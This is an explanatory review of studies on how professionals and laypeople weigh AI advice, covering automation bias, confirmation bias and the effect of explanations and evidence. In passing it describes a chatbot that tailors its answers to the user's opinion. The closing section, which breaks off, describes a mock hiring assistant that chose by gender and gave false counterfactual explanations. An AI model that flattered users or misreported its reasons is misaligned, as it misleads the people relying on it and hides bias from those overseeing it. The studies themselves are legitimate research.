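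The bottom row of the imaginary pathologist's results is probably extreme, because random variation with a standard deviation of 15 would account for most of the participants' unaided errors, which averaged about 14 points. The AI's coefficient would also be smaller if its estimates scattered more widely around the pathologist's impressions. Variation between readings could therefore explain a good part of the 0.44, but probably not all of it. The reliance score is much less informative, since even modest variation raises the score of someone who ignores the AI most of the way to 0.51.

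The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that the AI influenced people's judgments, because random variation would not bring those judgments closer to the truth. Random variation would not make people agree more, either. *National digital pathology projects in Switzerland* describes a study in which 69 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in ten images, first alone and then with an algorithm's result overlaid. Their estimates varied significantly less with the algorithm.

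The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. People may have partly recognised poor advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests, but variation between readings could also contribute to this difference. For example, a pathologist who would usually give an image the correct estimate of 30% might carelessly say 45% the first time. If the AI's estimate is 32% and the pathologist says 31% on the second reading without looking at it, that counts as taking good advice in full, although the pathologist has only returned to their usual judgment.

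Asking some participants to repeat the task without AI would have shown how much of the change was ordinary variation. The team published each participant's answers, so anyone could also count how often people moved from the AI's side of the threshold to the other side, a change the AI's number would rarely have caused. Revealing the advice straight after the first judgment would leave less time for that judgment to drift, though people can still change their minds when they look again. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that researchers used this method in one phase of a 2026 mammography experiment.

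### Wrong advice that resembles a wrong first estimate

Rosbach and colleagues define confirmation bias as accepting wrong advice because it matches a mistake the person has already made. They selected 216 judgments in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five points and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. In these judgments, the final estimate tended to be closer to the AI's when the first estimate had also been closer to it (coefficient 0.61), and they took this as a sign of confirmation bias.

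Someone who ignored the AI would show the same pattern even more strongly. Suppose this person estimates 20% both with and without the AI. If the AI's estimate is 25%, the difference between the person's final estimate and the advice is 5 points, and if the AI's estimate is 50%, the difference is 30 points. Measured by distance, the person would seem to accept the close advice and reject the distant advice, and the coefficient would be 1, though the advice had no effect in either case.

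A person who always moved 40% of the way to the AI's estimate, however close that was to their own, would have a coefficient of 0.6. The reported 0.61 means that people closed about 39% of the gap on average, and a higher coefficient would mean less acceptance of the advice. (As written, the paper's formulas would make all these coefficients negative, so it presumably has one of the subtractions the wrong way round.) The pattern isn't specific to shared mistakes either, since a supplementary analysis found a coefficient of 0.52 for final estimates within five points of the truth and 0.49 for those with the largest errors.

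Rosbach and colleagues recognise that people who ignored the AI or gave it a fixed weight could produce this result. They therefore looked at judgments where both the first and the final estimate were wrong, and estimated the weights separately for advice close to the first estimate and advice further from it.

| | Advice within 15 points of the first estimate | Advice further away |
|---|---|---|
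| Judgments | 78 | 139 |
| Coefficient of the AI's estimate (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Coefficient of own first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average reliance score | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The AI's coefficient is 0.17 higher when its advice is close to the pathologist's own number. Confirmation bias predicts a difference in this direction, whereas a fixed weight would give similar coefficients in both columns. But the evidence is weak, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.18 if the two sets of judgments are treated as independent. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower weight on close advice to a much higher one. The estimate for close advice is imprecise because the pathologist's number and the AI's are nearly the same, which makes their effects hard to separate.

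The two columns also contain different kinds of advice. The researchers kept close advice only if it was wrong in the same direction as the person, but they kept distant advice whether it was right or wrong. A difference between the columns could therefore come from the quality of the advice as well as its closeness.

The reliance scores add little, because random variation alone makes them higher when the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose someone ignores the AI, and their estimate changes by chance from 20 to either 14 or 26 on the second reading. Their average score is 0.56 if the AI's estimate was 24, but 0.17 if it was 50.

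The difference in confidence is large, but people and AI probably agree more often on images that are easy to read, and people would be more confident about those anyway. The researchers also asked about confidence in the unaided round, so they could have checked whether it rose more on the images where the AI agreed. Experiments that assign agreement at random avoid this problem.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

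The countdown seemed to increase the AI's influence. The average reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the coefficient of the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These wrong final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases on each side, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be chance.

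People were more likely to accept AI advice that was close to their own judgment, but this link was weaker under time pressure (the coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56). Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. They concluded that it had weakened the bias, perhaps because hurried people followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

That coefficient is roughly 1 minus the weight people give the AI, so it falls whenever they give the AI more weight. An increase in weight from 0.35 to 0.44 would produce exactly this drop, even if people had no preference for advice that agreed with them. The stronger reliance and the weaker "confirmation" are therefore largely the same result. The researchers could have tested their explanation by comparing close and distant advice with and without the countdown, but they ran the time-pressure analysis only on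 the original coefficient.

Hurried people may also be less consistent. Suppose that the imaginary pathologist who ignores the AI has a random variation of 12 points under time pressure, up from 10. The AI's coefficient then rises from 0.28 to 0.34, and the coefficient linking close advice to acceptance falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Both changes resemble those in the experiment, even though the pathologist still ignores the AI.

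Reliance scores fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between participants with less than 5 years and those with more than 15. Only two participants had less than 5 years of experience. Experienced pathologists may trust their own judgment more, but they may read images more consistently, which would also lower their scores.

The score also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate and rose by 0.08 for each extra point of confidence in the assisted one. *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more. Close advice could produce the same association, since it tends to raise the score and probably raises confidence too. The paper also cautions that experienced pathologists who rely less on the AI may be passing up accurate advice.

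## Professionals given advice that agrees or disagrees with them

With the pathologists, the effect of agreement was hard to separate from the effect of easy images. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whether the advice agrees. The person commits to an answer, and a mock AI then recommends either that answer or a different one. Easy cases and skilled people are equally common whether the advice agrees or disagrees, so a difference in how people respond must come from the agreement.

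In this design, the AI agrees or disagrees with participants at random, so its agreement gives no information about the right answer. Participants don't know this, which makes it harder to judge whether they reacted too strongly, because that depends on what they could reasonably have believed about the advice.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 cases and both are wrong in 4, so when they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time (64 of 68). They disagree in the other 32 cases, and each is right in 16 of those, so when they disagree, the person's answer is 50% likely to be right.

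An unbiased person should therefore become about 14 percentage points more confident in their original answer when the advice agrees, and 30 points less confident when it disagrees. The loss is bigger because disagreement is rarer and the gains and losses should cancel out over many cases. Confirmation bias would show up as a gain of more than 14 points or a loss of much less than 30.

Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the professional and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the same blurred image misleads both. In this table, each is still right in 80 cases out of 100.

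| Cases both get wrong | Cases both get right | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 64 | 94% |
| 8 | 68 | 89% |
| 12 | 72 | 86% |
| 16 | 76 | 83% |
| 20 (identical errors) | 80 | 80% |

In the bottom row, agreement should not raise confidence at all. A chatbot that adapts its answers to the user's opinion comes close to this case. In every row where disagreement can occur, the person and the advice are still equally likely to be right when they disagree. Someone who overlooks shared errors will become too confident after agreement, even if they have no wish to be proved right.

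### Police officers and mental health professionals

For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch police officers in May 2021 where they would go to intercept fleeing suspects. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total. Each scenario offered two locations, and a mock AI, modelled on a system that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one. The researchers had learnt from interviews which location officers would normally favour. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, officers expect a fast car to head for the highway, so recommending the location by the highway entrance counted as congruent advice. Some officers also saw a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation.

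The officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Congruent advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Congruent advice scored 0.38 points higher in the statistical model (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations made no clear difference. Their estimated gain was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40, which includes an effect as large as that of congruence.

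Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their figures show a milder preference, since even unexplained contrary advice scored above the middle of the trust scale. Some of the difference may also come from who was in each group. Among officers who saw no explanation, those given confirming advice had more trust in technology generally (5.60 against 5.03). Among officers who saw explanations, the two groups had nearly equal trust in technology, and confirming advice scored only 0.27 points higher than contrary advice.

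The effect on decisions was probably small too. Each extra point of trust went with about 27% higher odds of following the advice. By that estimate, officers' greater trust in congruent advice would raise the share who followed it from about 57% to 59%. Congruence could also affect decisions in ways the trust ratings don't measure, but the article doesn't test its effect on decisions directly.

The experiment can't show that the officers' preference was a bias. Because the researchers chose the congruent location from officers' general expectations, the contrary advice was worse by professional standards. An officer who doubts that robbers in a fast car will avoid the highway may be judging the recommendation on its merits. Defining congruence by each officer's own first choice would have avoided this problem, because each location would then have been congruent for some officers and contrary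 for others.

Selten and colleagues also infer that automation bias is less of a risk in this kind of work than in aviation or health care. To test that, they would need to know how many officers choose the unlikely location when no AI recommends it. A fifth group chose without a recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis. If 20% of that group had picked the unlikely location and 45% of officers did so on the AI's advice, the AI would have strongly influenced their choices, regardless of the trust ratings.

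In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students a written case, followed by a mock AI's assessment and its advice on triage (what care a patient needs and how urgently). Participants trusted the advice more, and accepted it more often, when it fitted their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them.

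People don't have to change their diagnosis to accept advice that matches it, so both biased and unbiased people would be expected to accept such advice more often. The experts' scepticism may also be reasonable. If a clinician is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors, the clinician is right in 69% of their yes-or-no disagreements. For a clinician who is right 60% of the time, the figure is 27%. The scepticism would be a bias if the self-declared experts were no more accurate than the others, or if they discounted the AI by more than their extra accuracy justified.

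### A name that fits a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to act as members of a Dutch school board and choose which of three teachers should lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score for her expected performance. The score came from either an algorithm or human experts, supposedly with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. An unbiased person would decide the same way in both cases, so this test doesn't require calculating how much weight agreement should get.

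The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent followed the score and dismissed her.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens followed the score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (12.3% against 8.6%, with both sources of the score combined). The evidence is weak (odds ratio 1.50, confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40). Nearly all of the difference came from participants who believed that human experts had produced the score, but the contrast between the two sources could be due to chance.

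Civil servants did the reverse, following the score less often for the teacher with the Moroccan surname (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, aided by an algorithm that took nationality into account, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, though they may also have wanted to give a respectable answer to a survey from a government-linked panel. The civil servants' result is evidence against the claim that decision makers trust AI more when it fits their stereotypes, which Selten and colleagues cite these experiments to support.

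Even the citizens' result may not show selective use of advice. The teacher with the Moroccan surname always had the lowest score, so participants who were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher regardless of score would have produced the same figures. Giving the surname to a teacher with a middling score in some versions would have separated prejudice from selective use of the score.

The experiments also found no sign that people defer to algorithms in particular. In a separate sample of 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the human experts' score. Among civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the experts. At least about four in five participants relied on the written evaluation instead, even though they had read that the score was 95% accurate.

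### Matching the advice to each person's first answer

By 2026, researchers were setting the advice separately for each participant. In the self-diagnosis experiment reported in *What's the Difference?*, 81 laypeople each read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave reasons for it. The recommendation matched the participant's choice in four cases and differed from it in the other four.

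Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI's advice disagreed with it and in 1.2% when the advice agreed. Their average confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. These effects were the same whether the AI had a warm, hesitating, human-like voice or a flat, mechanical one.

The paper acknowledges that automation bias alone could explain the changes of diagnosis, but argues that the lopsided confidence ratings are also evidence of confirmation bias, because someone who simply deferred to the AI would adjust equally in both directions. This overlooks that people who switch are then rating their confidence in a different diagnosis. Suppose someone is 60% sure of their answer to a yes-or-no question and thinks the AI is right 80% of the time. They should become 86% sure if the AI agrees, and if it disagrees they should switch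 to its answer and be 73% sure of that. So an unbiased person can become more confident in either case, and participants who switched did rate their confidence 0.24 points higher than before.

Better evidence comes from the 176 cases in which participants kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96-point rise after agreement. An unbiased person's confidence in the original answer should fall by more after disagreement than it rises after agreement. But the participants who kept their diagnosis probably trusted the AI less than average. If participants trusted the AI in 46% of cases, agreement might have raised their confidence by 1.75 points in those cases, and disagreement might have made them switch. If they mostly ignored it in the other 54%, agreement might have raised their confidence by just 0.3 points. The average rise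 would then be about 0.96 points, as reported, even if nobody favoured agreement. Asking participants how likely they thought each of the three diagnoses was, before and after the advice, would have tested whether they favoured agreement.

The paper also reports that people took longer to decide when the advice disagreed with them (6.0 seconds) than when it agreed (2.7 seconds). This is hardly a sign of bias either, since disagreement gave them a new decision to make.

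*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in a journal in August 2026. The 440 participants predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers always set above or below the prediction. Participants' confidence fell afterwards, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice.

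As the 80% example shows, disagreeing advice should lower people's confidence. Someone with a strong confirmation bias would have dismissed the advice and stayed just as sure. But no group received agreeing advice, so the experiment can't show whether people treat agreeing and disagreeing advice differently. There was also no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from answering the same question twice.

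Soleimanof and Neufeld also compared people by how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. These participants seem to have used the advice sensibly, relying on it when their own judgment was weak. Among people whose confidence matched poorly, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice.

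### Beliefs stated as probabilities

In *What's the Difference?*, a one-point rise on a seven-point scale could be too much or too little. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, came closest to measuring a departure from the unbiased standard, because they asked for probabilities and used a real AI of known accuracy. In this July 2026 experiment, 377 online participants looked at 160 photos of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. The AI then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. They could earn a bonus for accurate answers.

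The AI correctly classified 83% of those over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses these rates to calculate how much an unbiased person would change their belief. The calculation in the last column uses the person's first belief as stated and assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change | Change under Bayes' rule |
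|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
| About 45% | Over 21 | +8 points | +24 points |
| 65% | Over 21 | Close to 0 | +19 points |
| About 55% | Under 21 | −8 points | −32 points |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | −20 points | −7 points |

Participants gained almost no confidence when the AI agreed with a moderate belief, although they should have gained a good deal. When the AI contradicted a belief they had stated with near certainty, they changed their belief a lot. Confirmation bias would produce roughly the opposite pattern.

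The large changes may not have been excessive. Participants' first answers were right only 61.8% of the time, yet 14% of the probabilities they gave were between 96% and 100%, so many were far too sure. If people who said 2.5% should have said 25%, they should have moved to 48% after seeing the AI's advice, but they moved only to about 32%.

The small revisions in the middle are harder to justify, since they left accuracy at 66.2% when copying the AI would have given 76.3%. Half of the participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they revised their beliefs in much the same way as those who knew nothing about it. Convenience may be part of the reason, because when the AI agreed, participants could keep their number and go on to the next of 160 faces. In the self-diagnosis experiment, participants had to rate their confidence again and had just heard reasons for their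 diagnosis, which may be why agreement raised their confidence.

### Too trusting, or too attached to a first view

Researchers disagree about which way experts mainly err. The experiments with planted errors suggest that professionals trust AI too much. Bashkirova and Krpan, like Selten and colleagues, think professionals are more inclined to stick with their own view. This tendency would help professionals catch an AI's mistakes, but would also limit how far a fairer AI could correct their prejudices.

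Other research finds that people trust advice too little. Kovach and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who gave an AI's assessments too little weight, which Agarwal's team calls automation neglect. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a similar result for advice in general. People fell furthest short of what they could have achieved when their adviser was very good, because they accepted that the adviser knew more on average but too often relied on their own judgment in individual cases.

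The same person can show both automation bias and confirmation bias. For example, someone who disagrees with an AI might switch to its answer half of the time, without being able to tell which answer is right. In this example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its errors are independent of the person's.

| | Person right in 60 cases alone | Person right in 90 cases alone |
|---|---|---|
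| Correct answers given up | 6 | 9 |
| Mistakes kept despite correct advice | 16 | 4 |
| Final correct answers | 70 | 85 |
| Best fixed rule | Always follow the AI: 80 | Never follow it: 90 |

This person gives up half of their correct answers when the advice is wrong and keeps half of their mistakes when the advice is right. An experiment that planted errors would make them seem too trusting, while one that looked only at correct advice would make them seem stubborn. Whether trust or stubbornness does more harm depends on whether the AI is better than the person. The participants who judged faces resemble the left-hand column, as do the American physicians who scored lower with GPT-4's help than the model scored alone. For a specialist working with a weaker system, too much trust does more harm. The police and school-board scenarios had no known right answer, so they can't show which error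 would do more harm in those jobs.

Guidance from Health Education England, which oversaw training for the country's health service, warns clinicians against accepting AI advice uncritically because it fits their intuition, and against rejecting it without due thought because it doesn't. Reducing one error can easily increase the other. In a paper on AI advice for matching faces, Kokje et al. (2026) conclude that the right design depends on the context and the use.

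## Explanations: radiologists, recruiters and fact-checkers

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even though bad reasons should help people spot bad advice. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, note that people were no more accurate as a result. The participants who judged used-car prices for Mishra and colleagues also became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at judging when to follow it.

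Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice easier than solving the task alone. In a maze, for example, following a drawn route takes much less effort than finding one, so a wrong turn is easy to spot. Reading a long description of the same route may take as much effort as solving the maze, so people may prefer to accept the answer without checking it.

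### Three ways to present a diagnosis

Radiologists can check a diagnosis against the scan, so they are well placed to use an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, typed their diagnoses in their own words and had no time limit.

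One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with the most likely first, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers kept the model's own mistakes and added none.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
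| Radiologists (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which the only or first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| How often radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

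The last two rows show ranges because the researchers reported results separately for advice with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "following" means giving its top diagnosis.

Only the reasoning format was clearly better than having no AI. It was also better than the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). On cases from their own specialty, specialists' accuracy rose by about 13 points with reasoning and about 4 with the list.

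Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, while the list encourages automation bias. The experiment gives good evidence that this version of GPT-4 helped these radiologists more when it reasoned step by step, but much weaker evidence that they used the reasoning to find mistakes.

### Where the gain came from

The model's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning, 75% in the bare format, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the top diagnosis. The groups therefore received advice of different quality as well as different explanations. This may not matter to a hospital choosing a format, since better answers are a real advantage of asking a model to reason. But it makes it harder to tell how the explanations themselves affected the people who read them.

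We can calculate how often radiologists followed the advice overall from the reported percentages and group sizes. Those who saw only a diagnosis followed 89% of right diagnoses and 28% of wrong ones. Those who also saw the reasoning followed 92% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones, so they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

A radiologist who follows a right diagnosis gets the case right, so these rates also show where the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis came from:

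- Bare diagnosis: right advice in 75% of cases × followed 88.9% of the time = 66.7% of all cases
- Reasoning: right advice in 80% of cases × followed 92.4% of the time = 73.9% of all cases

The difference is 7.2 points, the same as the reported advantage. Cases with wrong advice seem to have added nothing to it. About 4.4 points came from the one extra case in which the model was right, and the other 2.8 from a slightly greater willingness to accept correct advice.

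Another result counts against the idea that radiologists caught errors by checking the steps in the AI's reasoning. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained mistakes and 90.8% of the time when it didn't. If they had relied on the steps, the mistakes should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis. They more likely compared the diagnosis with the scan and their own knowledge, which they could do just as well without the steps.

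Flawed reasoning wasn't a very good warning sign anyway. Going by the figures, the model's reasoning was flawed in eight of the 16 cases with a right diagnosis and in all four with a wrong one. The diagnosis was therefore right in 80% of all cases and in 67% (8 of 12) of those with flawed reasoning. Someone who rejected every diagnosis with flawed reasoning would have avoided four wrong answers but lost eight right ones. Sound reasoning was the more useful signal in these 20 cases, since it never led to a wrong diagnosis.

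Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, since its accuracy differed between formats. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the bare diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. This supports their interpretation, but the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses as equally plausible. The model made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format, and it made few of them: five wrong diagnoses in the bare format, seven at the top of the list and four with reasoning. One or two unusually plausible mistakes could therefore make a format look much worse than it is.

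They also looked separately at the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 77.6% on these cases without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. The benefit of reasoning was no longer significant, and radiologists did slightly better with the list.

The comparison suggests that the format matters little when the advice is right, but it provides almost no evidence about how the format affects the way people handle wrong advice. The percentages cover eight cases, and the list group gave only 10 wrong answers out of 240, so the model must have been right in nearly all of the cases.

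A cleaner experiment would give all the radiologists the same diagnosis for each case, right or wrong, but show some only the diagnosis, others the diagnosis with reasoning, and others the diagnosis at the top of a list. If the radiologists also recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, researchers could count how many of those who followed wrong advice had first been correct.

### Why a list might make people less critical

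Radiologists who saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses were poor at telling right advice from wrong, even though doctors learn to write such lists themselves so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. They followed the first diagnosis on the list at most 24 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap was about 60 points when the AI gave a diagnosis alone and when it gave one with reasoning.

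In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. In the other four, it wasn't on the list at all. A list of two would therefore have included the right diagnosis as often as the list of five did, and radiologists would have had less to read.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about others. They cite a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein of how people judge whether a branching diagram of possible causes is complete. The apparent completeness of the list could explain why radiologists failed to find a diagnosis that it omitted, but it explains less well why they passed over one listed second.

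The radiologists mostly picked the top entry on the list, which looks more like deference to the model's ranking than confirmation bias. A list could also encourage confirmation bias, since five suggestions are more likely than one to include the diagnosis a doctor already had in mind, but doctors would then pick the entry that matched their idea, wherever it ranked.

The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may also have been harder to reject. When a model ranks the right answer second, its first choice is often a close rival that would tempt a radiologist even without AI. Researchers could use the study's published data to help separate these explanations. They could split the seven cases by whether the right diagnosis was on the list, then compare the answers for each set with those of the group without AI.

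Spitzer and colleagues think lists may become more useful as models improve, which is plausible because following the first entry does little harm when it is nearly always right. In their experiment, though, the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, physicians who saw a model's list also sometimes did worse than the model. Readers of a list can lose accuracy by accepting a wrong first entry or by choosing another entry when the first was right.

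### Evidence that people can open for themselves

Reasoning written by a model is only as reliable as the model, so another way to help people check advice is to show them the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) separated the reasoning from the evidence. They asked 208 online participants, none recruited as professional fact-checkers, to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, everyone saw the AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents on which it had based the verdict.

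One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI labelled this false. Some participants read an explanation of the verdict, which pointed to a passage in the evidence where the author had written that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Others read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which described how parts of the evidence agreed with the claim or conflicted with it. A third group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

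Participants had five minutes per claim and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 37 | 39 | 37 |
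| Opened all of the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those were right or wrong, but they did change how people reached their decisions. Participants without an explanation usually read all the evidence, while many of those with one looked at less of it and did about as well.

This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. Two short documents in the same window were already easy to check, so an explanation could save effort but had little room to improve accuracy. It might help more if someone had a hundred pages to search and it pointed to a passage they could find and judge. In written comments, some participants described spotting errors in the AI's logic or noticing that an explanation didn't match the evidence.

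An explanation that quoted the evidence selectively could be dangerous, because people who have read a convincing explanation are less likely to open the document that contradicts it. Warren and colleagues recognise this risk. They checked all the explanations and lightly edited some, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of deliberately misleading explanations.

The researchers conclude that access to the evidence allowed people to evaluate the AI successfully whichever explanation they saw. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. In an earlier experiment that provided links to outside sources, people clicked on one only 22 to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably led more people to use them, although the task also gave participants little else to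 do.

But every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Measuring that would require a group without documents, preferably tested both with and without explanations. Even with the evidence available, participants used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The option of doing more research may also have made people look more cautious than they would be at work, because choosing it had no downside in the experiment and they never had to say whether the claim was true.

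Participants used 63% of the AI's verdicts when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. The stated certainty was no guide to whether a verdict was correct, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and in ordinary use a higher percentage might well justify more trust.

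### Reasons that people cannot check

Some explanations describe what influenced an AI's answer but give people no independent way to judge whether it was right. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested such an explanation with 200 online participants. They judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000 and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. About half also saw a chart of how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. The researchers manipulated the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

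On average, participants gave up 1.0 correct answers and corrected 0.6 mistakes, so the advice made them slightly worse. The AI was right half of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than a coin toss, so they would have done better to ignore its advice. The reported correlations imply that people who saw the chart gave up about 0.3 more correct answers than those who didn't, and corrected about 0.1 more mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern, but the effect here was small enough to be chance. The correlation between seeing an explanation and giving up correct answers was 0.105, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.24.

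Matschak and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations can increase over-reliance by making people think the AI is more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Participants who believed these things gave up more correct answers. But they filled in the questionnaire after the task, and someone who has just followed an AI many times may call it competent to justify having done so. The experimenters randomly assigned who saw the chart but not how much participants trusted the AI, so they can't tell whether trust led to the mistakes or the mistakes led to trust.

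Some explanations can make AI advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. For example, a chart showing that mileage lowers a car's value may seem reasonable even when the AI's final price is badly wrong. To find the error, a person would need to know how much the mileage should lower the price, and someone who knew that would hardly need the AI.

Experience may not fully protect people from such persuasion. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that recommendations with reasons can lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Giving reasons doesn't always persuade people, though. A one-sentence explanation made no clear difference to the Dutch police officers' trust.

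### A hiring assistant with a hidden preference

An explanation can also be plausible in every case while hiding a pattern across many cases. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, studied this with online volunteers who played hiring managers. The volunteers saw 60 pairs of candidates and chose whom to hire from each pair, based on photos and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They decided on the first 20 pairs alone, the next 20 with an AI assistant, and the last 20 alone.

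In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs had one man and one woman. In these pairs, the assistant always recommended the man to half of the participants and always recommended the woman to the other half. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different recommendation. For example, an explanation might be that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been higher.

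These explanations were false. The assistant chose by gender, so a higher education score would not have changed its choice. The researchers made the explanations believable by picking a quality on which the rejected candidate scored lower. A participant could confirm from the scores that B had less education without learning why the assistant had rejected B.

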